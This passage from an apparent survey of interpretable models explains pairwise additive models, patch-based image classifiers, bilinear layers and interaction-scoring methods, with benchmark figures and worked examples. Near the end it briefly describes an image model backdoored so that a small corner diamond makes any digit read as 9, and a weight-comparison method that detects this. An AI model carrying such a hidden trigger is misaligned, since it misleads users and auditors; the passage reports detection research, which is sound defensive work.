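| Song Year | 515,345 | 90 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.894 | 0.791 |
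| Higgs Boson (AUC) | 11,000,000 | 28 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.823 |
| MIMIC-III deaths (AUC) | 32,254 | 30 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.840 | 0.844 |

Pairs of features gave most of the improvement on nearly every dataset where interactions helped. On Bike Sharing, pairs cut the error by two thirds, and larger groups did not reduce it further. On Appliances Energy, all the models with interactions predicted worse than the model without them, because the extra terms fitted noise in the training data.

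The dense network was clearly best only on the two largest datasets. Enouen and Liu infer that these contain important interactions of more than five features, though the dense network's much larger layers could also explain part of its lead. On Bike Sharing, the dense network barely improved on the purely additive model, whereas in the 2018 comparison by Tsang and colleagues a dense network had less than half the additive model's error on the same data. Enouen and Liu's dense network was probably poorly trained on Bike Sharing, so SIAN's large advantage over it there is only weak evidence that SIAN is better.

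The groups that the search finds can also improve other models. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg's *Node-GAM* builds additive and pairwise models from decision trees that gradient descent can train. The pairwise version had an error of 0.222 on California Housing, well below any SIAN. When Enouen and Liu extended it to include the feature triples from their search, the error fell to 0.175, the lowest in the study. On Wine Quality it fell from 0.521 to 0.496. SIAN's ReLU sub-networks learn very smooth functions, which may make them worse at predicting house prices that change from one district to the next.

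Training many small networks one after another is slow, so Enouen and Liu placed them all in one large network with block-diagonal weight matrices. This cut the training time of a Bike Sharing model with all 78 pairs from 160 minutes to 5.

### Other ways to choose the pairs

Bouchiat and colleagues first fit their Bayesian NAM without interactions and use it to select pairs, so they don't need to train a separate dense network. They score each pair of features by the mutual information between the final output weights of the two sub-networks, which is −½ log(1 − ρ²) if the weights have a posterior correlation of ρ. They then add a joint sub-network for each of the ten highest-scoring pairs and continue training.

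On MIMIC-III, this raised the AUC from 79.6% to 80.2%, compared with 80.6% for unrestricted boosted trees. It brought no gain on HiRID, another intensive-care database. The fit improved on all nine small regression datasets, sometimes only slightly, and hardly changed on five classification datasets.

At least in regression, the score can be misleading because the correlation between two weights depends on how the sub-networks' outputs vary together in the data. The additive model's errors affect this correlation only through the overall noise level. The score can therefore be near zero for independent features that interact strongly, and high for correlated features that don't interact. FAST avoids this problem by working directly on the residual.

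A model can also select pairs during training. dnamite multiplies each pair term by a gate between 0 and 1 and penalizes open gates, so gradient descent closes the gates of unhelpful pairs. Kishimoto and colleagues choose pairs with the selection layers described in the previous section. Their hardest test had 4,296 features, or 9.2 million possible pairs. Adding 500 pair networks to 500 single-feature networks raised accuracy on this test from 78.0% to 80.1%. An EBM with pairs reached 78.3%, and XGBoost, an unrestricted boosted-tree method, reached 82.0%. The gain was smaller on spoken letters, from 95.8% to 96.5%, and adding pairs did not help on two further datasets.

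More recent work finds candidate interactions using tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables that can predict on a new one without further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies one such model, TabPFN, to a dataset. For each row, the method masks different combinations of features and identifies the interactions that best account for the changes in TabPFN's output. It then counts how often each interaction appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM. Each selected interaction can include up to three features.

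They compared nine selection methods on 79 datasets, with between one and eight interactions in the EBM. In regression, their method had an average rank of 3.52, against 4.64 for FAST and 5.16 for RuleFit, which takes its interactions from a random forest. In classification, the ranks were 3.05, 3.81 and 4.31. Ranks don't show how much the errors differed. The choice of method mattered less as the number of interactions grew. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, and so at most 36 pairs. Wide tables would be a better test, because there FAST has thousands of pairs to score and can't consider triples.

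*BAM* (Koike, 2026) simplifies the terms as well as selecting them. Every term in the Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) is a single hill or valley over two features, with elliptical contours that may be wider on one side than the other. Training adjusts the term's centre, height, widths and angle, and selects its two features much as the selection layers of Kishimoto and colleagues do. If training selects the same feature for both inputs, the term becomes a curve over that one feature. The result depends heavily on the starting values, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

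### How accurate pairwise models are now

In experiments published in November 2026, Koike compared additive, pairwise and unrestricted models on the same data splits. The table gives root-mean-square errors, and the last row is for whichever unrestricted model did better, XGBoost or a dense network.

| Model | California Housing | Bike Sharing | White wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 |
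| BAM, 15 terms | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 |
| Better unrestricted model | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 |

Adding the pairs closed the whole gap between the additive and unrestricted models on house prices, 85% of the gap on bicycle rentals, and about half on wine. BAM's simple shapes captured much of the interaction in bicycle rentals but did worse than plain curves on the other two datasets. On three classification tasks, pairs raised the EBM's AUC by at most 0.008. XGBoost and the EBM ran with default settings, so tuning could change these gaps.

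Pairwise models do less well on larger benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten comparisons out of eleven, and a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. The tuned EBM, averaged over several configurations, reached 1,292. The best entry, a carefully tuned dense network called RealMLP, reached 1,569. This gap implies that RealMLP would beat the EBM about 83% of the time. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's.

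Pretrained models have since performed even better. In the November 2026 rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), which cover 51 datasets and 99 methods, Kumo-Tabular won 95% of its comparisons without tuning and had a rating of 1,957.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed older work, covering 143 papers and 430 datasets, and found that neither kind of model consistently performed better. Additive models were particularly competitive on small datasets. Few of the networks in those papers were likely as strong as the current leading models, so the review probably understates what an unrestricted model can now achieve.

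The EBM remains a strong choice among interpretable methods for predicting numbers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best on the regression tasks. In classification, the ranking of methods was not stable, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best.

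### Reading a model with many heat maps

The EBM's accuracy in Koike's table comes with many plots. By default, the software allows five pair terms per feature. This is enough for every possible pair on the California data (28 heat maps) and the wine data (55), and for 65 of the 78 pairs on the bicycle data. A reader would have to combine one curve with seven heat maps to find the full effect of latitude on a house price.

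Some plots matter more than others, however. In Enouen and Liu's bicycle model, a heat map of hour and working day and a curve for temperature together explained 84% of the variance in rentals. The heat map showed peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and steady demand through the afternoon on other days. A reader can learn most of what such a model does from a few plots of its most important terms, but still needs to look at the rest to check it for errors.

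Terms with three features are harder to display. Enouen and Liu showed how latitude, longitude and population combine by mapping three regions twice, once for a low population and once for a high one. A large population went with higher prices on the rural northern coast but not in the big cities. They attribute this to the census, which divides cities into smaller districts, so that a district's population is a poor measure of how crowded it is.

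Koike objects that even a single curve or heat map from an EBM can be too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. On the *Titanic* passenger data, an EBM with only half as many pairs as features still produced jagged functions of age and fare. A BAM with three terms was much easier to follow. One term raised the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, another lowered it for adults in third class, and the third raised it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. A model this simple is useful when the main patterns are enough, but on the house price data the simplification reduced accuracy more than leaving out all interactions did.

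*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces heat maps with several curves per feature. Its model, CALM, might have one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. To find such conditions, the researchers train a boosted-tree model and look for ways to split the data so that a feature has nearly the same effect on every case within each part. They keep the splits that help most in reproducing the boosted trees' predictions, then fit the curves to the original data. With two conditions per curve, CALM can also express some interactions among three features.

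On bicycle rentals, CALM closed 83% of the gap between an additive model and GA2M. Across 24 datasets, it was never less accurate than the additive model and needed only about eight more curves. It matched or beat the EBM with pairs on more than half of the datasets. A reader can still miss jumps in the model's predictions. In the bicycle model, temperature has different curves for day and night, so changing the hour can also change temperature's contribution. The plot for the hour marks these switches with a dotted line.

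In a user study by the same researchers, 25 people used both kinds of plot to answer questions and were more accurate with CALM's curves than with GA2M's heat maps. The study was small and run by the designers of one of the models, but it directly tested whether people can use the plots, which accuracy benchmarks do not.

An additive model with fewer features has fewer plots to read, but *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that such models often have higher errors on minority classes. A modeller who removes terms to make a model easier to read should therefore check the errors for each class separately, because the average error can be low even when the error on a minority class is high. The paper also compares three additive models of COMPAS reoffending data that predicted about equally well but had very different curves.

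## Image and language networks: summed patches and bilinear layers

The additive models described so far suit tables, where a column such as income or latitude means something by itself. A single pixel or word usually means much less. An additive model of single pixels can still do fairly well when every image shows a centred object, as with the clothing images that Kishimoto and colleagues used, but it has more trouble when position, colour and background vary. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues report that a linear model of the pixels reached only 23% accuracy on photographs of house-number digits, while a network with one layer of ReLUs reached 85.7%.

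Researchers have therefore limited interactions in other ways. BagNets, a family of image classifiers, prevent interactions between distant regions of an image. Bilinear layers, which work in both image and language networks, let every pair of inputs interact, but only through their product, with a coefficient that researchers can calculate from the weights.

### Adding up the evidence from patches

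*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, which are modified versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Each unit in a convolutional network takes input from a small neighbourhood of the layer below. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. With 3×3 filters, a first-layer unit has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. A second-layer unit combines neighbouring first-layer units, so its receptive field is at least 5 pixels wide. After many layers, the top units depend on much of the image.

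BagNets replace most of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which combine values at a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. Brendel and Bethge made three versions, whose top units depend on patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into one score per class. The model then averages each class's scores over all patches and uses the softmax function to convert the averages into probabilities that sum to 1. Here is a made-up example with four patches and two classes.

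| Class | Wheel | Saddle | Road | Sky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Car | 5 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The softmax gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.73. Replacing the saddle with more sky lowers the average for "bicycle" by (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, whatever the other three patches show, so the four-corner difference for any two patches is zero. This holds for the averages but not the probabilities, because the softmax comes after the averaging, like a link function. The model can't represent combinations of patches, so four separate wheels would score 6 for "bicycle", twice as much as the picture of an actual bicycle.

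A BagNet is thus an additive model whose features are patches, all scored by the same network. Because the network is shared, a patch's score doesn't depend on its position, so the model ignores how the patches are arranged. Additivity alone doesn't require this. Nothing limits interactions within a patch, so all 3,267 colour values in a patch 33 pixels wide may interact. The patches overlap, so two pixels can interact whenever some patch contains both.

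### What BagNets suggested about ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class is among the five the model scores highest. The last column of the table shows how closely the BagNets' class scores correlated with those of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network.

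| Patch width | Share of the image's area | Top-5 accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | – | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% | 0.88 |

Older methods that counted local patterns had reached at most 75%. BagNets with 17-pixel patches matched AlexNet, a network from 2012, and those with 33-pixel patches came within 2.5 points of VGG-16's 90.1%. BagNets were slower than ResNet-50, processing 155 images per second compared with 570.

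The patch scores made some errors easy to understand. One BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. In another image, green slices of cucumber led a BagNet to mistake a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple. VGG-16 also misclassified this image.

Brendel and Bethge then tested whether ordinary networks also rely on separate pieces of local evidence. They masked every second patch in every second row, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the joint change in a class score equals the sum of the separate changes. In VGG-16, the joint change and the sum correlated closely for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts interacted little. Deeper networks showed more interaction. However, correlation is a lenient test, because it would be perfect even if the joint change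 were always twice the sum.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves local texture but not overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many such images very hard to recognise. BagNet scores also identified the regions that other networks depended on. Masking the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest reduced VGG-16's average probability for its leading class to 0.151, compared with 0.162 for the best of four methods that had full access to VGG-16.

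Brendel and Bethge concluded that deep networks had improved on the older pattern-counting methods mostly through better tuning, and less through a different strategy. Their case concerns convolutional networks of the 2010s and is strongest for VGG-16, since the scrambling algorithm does not work on ResNets or DenseNets. Many newer image networks are vision transformers, in which attention layers repeatedly mix information across regions, as *SAP-ViT* (2026) points out. By the top layer, each patch's values depend on the rest of the image, so adding up patch scores there does not remove interactions between patches. The SAP-ViT model splits its predictions into such scores, but can map them back to the input only approximately.

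### Later models that add up patches

More recent work has applied non-overlapping patches to narrower tasks. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) divides a chest X-ray into 64 patches of 64×64 pixels and applies the same network to each. Even neighbouring pixels can't interact if a patch boundary separates them. After training on 223,414 X-rays, the model reached an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network given the whole image.

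The patch scores also located abnormalities better than a common method that derives a heatmap from a network's gradients. The highest-scoring point lay inside the area radiologists had marked in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for the gradient method. Such a map can reveal when a model relies on the wrong evidence. Wienholt and colleagues mention an earlier network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the "L" and "R" markers on X-rays. The nearly equal AUCs suggest that local evidence is enough for most of the 14 labels, but a single figure could hide worse performance on one of them. For example, whether a heart is enlarged depends on its width relative to the chest, which no single patch shows.

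The scale on which a model adds its patch scores also matters. Wienholt and colleagues average the scores before converting them into a probability, so one patch with a very high score can decide the result. *Look Closer* (2026), which detects AI-generated images, converts each patch's score into a probability before averaging, so with 64 patches, no single patch can change the result by more than 1/64. This limit protects against one misleading patch, but it could also hide a small, clear sign of disease.

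### Replacing the activation with a product

Bilinear layers let distant inputs interact, but in a simpler way. They have been most useful for studying language models, which predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Most of these models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different words. Between the attention layers, a small dense network processes a list of numbers for each word. A bilinear layer can replace this dense network, and its inputs are then the numbers in the list rather than the words themselves.

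For an input x, a bilinear layer computes

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where W, V and P are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The layer has no activation function. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using such layers because their calculations are much easier to analyse than those of a ReLU layer. Each hidden unit a multiplies two weighted sums, which expand into products of pairs:

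(Σᵢ wₐᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ vₐⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wₐᵢvₐⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Each output adds up these units with weights pₐ from one row of P, so it is also a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ. The coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is the sum of pₐwₐᵢvₐⱼ over all the units. Because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, an analyst can split their combined coefficient evenly between the two, which gives a symmetric interaction matrix Q for each output.

Each off-diagonal entry of Q gives the strength of a pairwise interaction, and each diagonal entry multiplies the square of one input. The four-corner difference for inputs i and j is 2Qᵢⱼ(a − a′)(b − b′), whatever the other inputs are. The weights of a ReLU unit give only an upper limit on the interaction, because it also depends on where the kink falls. A single bilinear layer creates no interactions of order 3 or higher.

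Suppose a layer has two inputs and one hidden unit, with weights of 2 and 1 in W, 1 and 2 in V, and 1 in P.

| x₁, x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ | Output | 2.25(x₁ + x₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The output is 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂², and its four-corner difference is 9 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 5, the coefficient of x₁x₂. Q therefore has diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of 2.5.

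Without added constants, a bilinear layer can't produce linear terms such as 3x₁, and it gives the same output for x and −x. Adding a constant to each weighted sum before the multiplication supplies the linear terms.

### Reading patterns from the weights

With hundreds of inputs, Q contains far too many pairs to examine one by one. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, therefore rewrite each output as a sum of squares:

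λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector e is a pattern of weights over the inputs, and e·x measures how well the input matches it. The eigenvalue λ sets the size and sign of the pattern's contribution to the output. In the two-input example, the eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5, and the output is 2.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)². Keeping only the first term gives the last column of the table, which is wrong by 0.25 in two rows and exact in the others.

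In this form, the output is again an additive model. Each feature is the input's match with one pattern, and every shape function is a parabola. For 512 inputs, 512 patterns replace 130,816 pairs. But each pattern can mix all the original inputs, and each output has its own set of patterns, so the method helps only if a few patterns dominate and people can understand them.

In small image classifiers, the patterns were often recognizable. For handwritten digits, the strongest patterns resembled pen strokes. The two largest positive patterns for the digit 5 detected its horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detected its lower part. For images of clothing, the patterns detected edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest patterns were also similar across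 training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

Pearce and colleagues also checked the method on a task with a known answer. They trained a bilinear network to recognise images that resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The weights had one large eigenvalue, and its pattern was the target image. This task was easy for the method because a squared match treats a pattern and its negative alike. In a stronger test, the researchers used the patterns to calculate, without running the model, changes to the input that made it misread digits. These changes lowered accuracy more than random rearrangements of them did. In a model trained without added noise, the researchers could cause errors by altering only pixels near the edge of the image, where the patterns had revealed overfitting.

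Language models are harder to analyse because individual entries in their internal lists rarely mean anything. Pearce and colleagues therefore first trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each list as a sum of a few directions, many of which correspond to recognisable topics or types of word. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found an output direction that promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. The interaction matrix for this output worked much like a logical AND, in that a direction for words such as "not" had to occur together with one for negative words such as "bad". Two patterns reproduced the output's strength with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the output was active.

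They chose this example because it was clear, but larger models gave similar results. In models with up to 335 million parameters, two patterns reproduced most active output directions with a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The result also depended on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of its quality hardly changed. Because the autoencoder is trained on data, the analysis of language models did not use the weights alone.

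### Stacking bilinear layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies outputs of the first. If one hidden unit computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₃x₄, a unit in the next layer can multiply them and create an interaction of order 4. Each layer doubles the largest possible number of factors, so L layers allow interactions of order up to 2ᴸ. Dooms and colleagues add a constant input to every layer, since otherwise every term would have exactly 2ᴸ factors. The bound requires the rest of the network to use only sums and products, which excludes standard attention because it contains a softmax.

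A 224×224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, fewer than 2¹⁸, so with 18 layers the bound no longer excludes any interaction. Even three layers on 256 inputs allow about 500 trillion terms, too many to list, so Dooms and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the most important directions at each layer while taking the whole stack into account.

They applied it to a three-layer model of the house-number digits and could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. In the first two layers, products with the constant accounted for about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Multiplying by a constant only rescales an input, so these layers mostly added, and most of the multiplication of inputs by each other took place in the third. The model could have formed interactions of order 8, but it seems to have relied mainly on pairs. With one to four layers, such models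 were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks on this task.

### The cost in performance, and how far the designs have scaled

In language models, the main alternative to the bilinear layer is the gated layer, which applies an activation function to one of the two weighted sums before multiplying them. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) found that bilinear layers were clearly worse than gated ones, with perplexity about 20 points higher (lower perplexity means better text prediction). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) found almost no difference in transformers, reporting average scores of 73.81 for bilinear layers and 73.95 for a gated version on a set of language-understanding tests.

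Pearce and colleagues compared small language models of about 30 million parameters. When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the best gated model had a loss of 1.321. The gated model needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear one. With equal training time, the losses were practically the same.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear and gated layers. Also replacing the softmax in attention with products required about 4% more training data. However, that version had 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed for this comparison that both kinds of attention ran equally fast. Riggs estimates that the new attention is between 15% worse and 10% better.

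In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) trained networks of nearly 200 layers on ImageNet, using products instead of activation functions. Their convolutional model, with about 26 million parameters, put the correct class first for 83.9% of images, compared with 83.0% for a similar network with activation functions. Their attention-based model, with about 57 million parameters, and its counterpart with activation functions both reached 85.2%. Replacing the products with sums in a smaller model reduced its accuracy by 22.3 percentage points, which shows how much these networks depend on interactions.

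Wang and colleagues want networks that can work on encrypted data, where activation functions take a lot of computation, and they do not try to interpret the weights. Their main models also divide each layer's values by a measure of their spread, so the outputs are not strictly sums of products. A version with only additions and multiplications reached 82.7%. The networks needed special scaling and careful training, because multiplying large numbers in layer after layer can make training unstable.

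Bilinear layers are not widely used in language models, despite their competitive accuracy. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers remain the default in deployed models and that a bilinear model must be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues offer a possible shortcut, which is to remove the activation function gradually from an existing model while training it further. They did this with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, using another 400 million word fragments. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

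Bilinear layers have been scaled much further than the analysis of a whole network's weights. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate from the weights how similar two networks are over a broad range of inputs. They trained an image model to read any house-number digit with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Its outputs on normal images hardly changed, but the weight-based measure detected the difference and located it mainly in the output for 9. An auditor would need a clean version of the model, because the method compares the model before and after the change. They used the method on image models with one bilinear layer and on a language model with two attention layers and no bilinear layers between them, and they acknowledge that it does not apply to most leading architectures. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable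 manifolds* (2026) works around this limit by fitting squares and products to the internal values of existing language models, though the resulting weights describe those values and not how the model computes them.

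## Scoring interactions in a trained network from its outputs

Most networks have neither separate sub-networks nor bilinear layers, and an analyst may not have access to their weights. Many methods therefore change the inputs and record how the output responds. Unlike methods that detect interactions from the weights, these give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function.

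The methods can disagree even about a single ReLU unit. For example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 at the input (1,1). Most methods explain this output by comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input that represents missing information. Here the baseline is (0,0), where f is 0.

| Method | Result at (1,1) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ for each feature |
| Second derivative | 0 |
| Four-corner difference | 1 |
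| H-statistic, all four corners equally common | H² = ⅓ |
| Integrated Hessians, after smoothing | 0.35 for the pair, 0.33 for each feature |
| Archipelago | strength 1, contribution 1 for the pair |

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution when the features switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. The feature that switches second adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The additive function ½x₁ + ½x₂ has the same Shapley values, so these values don't reveal the interaction. As an earlier section showed, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) doesn't reveal it either, but the four-corner difference does, with a value of 1.

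### The H-statistic

The H-statistic, from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measures interaction over a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence functions. To compute Fⱼ(xⱼ), an analyst fixes feature j at one value, takes the other features from each row of the data in turn, and averages the predictions. Fⱼₖ is the same average with two features fixed. After shifting each function so that its mean is zero, the analyst computes

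H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ]² / Σ F²ⱼₖ,

where both sums run over the rows of the data. If the features do not interact, Fⱼₖ equals Fⱼ + Fₖ and the statistic is zero. Otherwise it is the share of the pair's joint variation that two separate curves can't reproduce.

For the ReLU unit, suppose the four corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are equally common. In that order, the centred joint function is −¼, −¼, −¼ and ¾, and the two single-feature functions add up to −½, 0, 0 and ½. Subtracting these sums from the joint function leaves ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼. Their squares sum to ¼, compared with ¾ for the joint function, so H² is ⅓.

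An interaction can have a high H² and still matter little to the model. On balanced data, both XOR and 0.01 × XOR have an H² of 1, because the denominator shrinks along with the interaction. To measure importance, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model instead. They also give a version that tests whether a feature interacts with any others, and another for interactions among three features. Computing H² for a pair takes about N² model evaluations on N rows, because each row needs an average over all the rows. With 1,000 rows, that is a million evaluations per pair, unless the analyst uses a sample.

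Even a model trained on purely additive data will usually have an H² above zero, because it fits some noise. To estimate how large H² gets by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions, and train the full model again on these artificial outcomes. Repeating this gives a range of H² values to expect without interactions. For a large network, the repeated training could take far more computation than the statistic itself.

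### Integrated Hessians

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) builds on Integrated Gradients, which averages the output's slope in each feature along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For the ReLU unit, the slope is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second half, so each feature gets ½, as with Shapley values.

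Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to the attribution itself, to measure how much feature j affects the attribution of feature i. For two different features, this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

All the Γ values, including a main effect Γᵢᵢ for each feature, add up to f(x) − f(x′). This formula would give only zeros for a ReLU network, so Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with the SoftPlus function, (1/b) log(1 + eᵇᶻ), a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as b grows. The replacement requires no retraining.

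As b grows, Γ₁₂ for the ReLU unit approaches ¼ log 2, or about 0.173. The pair's total interaction, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁, is then about 0.35, and each feature has a main effect of about 0.33. Yet neither feature changes the output when the other is at the baseline. The method gives them main effects because it evaluates the network only on the diagonal path, where both features change together. For the product x₁x₂, the method also assigns each feature a main effect of ¼, which leaves only half of the output for the pair.

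According to Janizek and colleagues, 300 points on the path are usually enough, and about 50 often are. Stronger smoothing (a smaller b) reduces the number of points needed but makes the smoothed function less like the original network. The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed with many features, because a graphics processor can compute the second derivatives for many pairs in parallel. It finished on 1,000 inputs with 500 features, while the researchers estimated that a sampled version of a Shapley-based score would take 1,000 hours.

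### Archipelago

Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separates two questions: whether features interact, and how much they contribute together. Its detector squares the four-corner difference between the input x* and the baseline x′ in two contexts and averages the results:

ωᵢⱼ = ½[D²ᵢⱼ(others at x*) + D²ᵢⱼ(others at x′)].

Here D is the four-corner difference, which the full formula also divides by the distances between the feature values. Within each of the two contexts, different pairs share many evaluations, so with 40 features, 1,642 evaluations cover all 780 pairs. Checking every context would take 2⁴⁰ evaluations, or about a trillion.

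The method then merges pairs that share a feature. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, for example, it joins all three features into one set, as the groves of Chen and Ye do. This keeps the explanation short but overstates the interaction order. The contribution of a set I is the change in output when only its features leave the baseline:

φ(I) = f(x* on I, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′).

An interaction score and a contribution can have opposite signs. Suppose a model's sentiment score is −2 for "bad", −2 for "awful", −3 for both and 0 for neither. The four-corner difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, because the second word adds less than it would alone, but the pair's contribution is −3. Tsang and colleagues argue that readers want the contribution, and that other methods mislead them by presenting the interaction score as an attribution. Readers still need the interaction score if they want to know whether the words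 act separately.

The detector assumes that a large interaction never requires a particular mixture of actual and baseline values. Suppose an output appears only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ have their actual values and x₄, x₅ and x₆ have their baseline values. For every pair, at least one of the other four features has the wrong value in each context, so all 15 pairs score zero.

### Masking as a game

Shapley values come from game theory, where players form coalitions and each coalition earns some value. In a network, the features are the players, and v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their values and the analyst masks the rest, for instance with baseline values. With d features, this defines 2ᵈ numbers. The Möbius transform divides them into one term for each subset:

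m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), over all subsets T of S.

For a single feature, m is the change from unmasking it alone. For a pair, m is the four-corner difference with all other features masked. For a triple, m is v minus the starting value, the three single terms and the three pair terms. Adding the terms for all subsets of S gives v(S) exactly. The ReLU unit has one nonzero term, m({1,2}) = 1.

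Listing every term would describe the masked outputs completely, but there are usually far too many. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) builds on a proof that, under certain conditions, only a few terms are large in a well-trained network. Those few still have to be found, and they may involve many features. Interaction indices instead report scores only for sets of up to a chosen number of features, and incorporate terms involving more features into those scores.

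### Folding a triple into pairs

The product x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, has only one nonzero Möbius term, which is 1 for the triple. An index that stops at pairs needs a rule for handling this term. For the pair x₁ and x₂, the four-corner difference is 0 when x₃ is masked and 1 when it is present.

The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player and puts it in random order with the other features. Since x₃ comes before the pair in half the orders, the score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces the Shapley-Taylor index, which orders all three features separately and uses the features that come before both members of the pair. x₃ comes first in one third of these orders, so the score is ⅓.

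The Shapley interaction index gives each pair of features 1/(t − 1) of every Möbius term that contains the pair, where t is the number of features in the term. The Shapley-Taylor index, when computed only up to pairs, divides the term equally among its t(t − 1)/2 pairs. The table also includes Faith-Shap and Integrated Hessians, with both directions of each pair added together.

| Score for x₁x₂x₃ | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
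|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ⅓ | – | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
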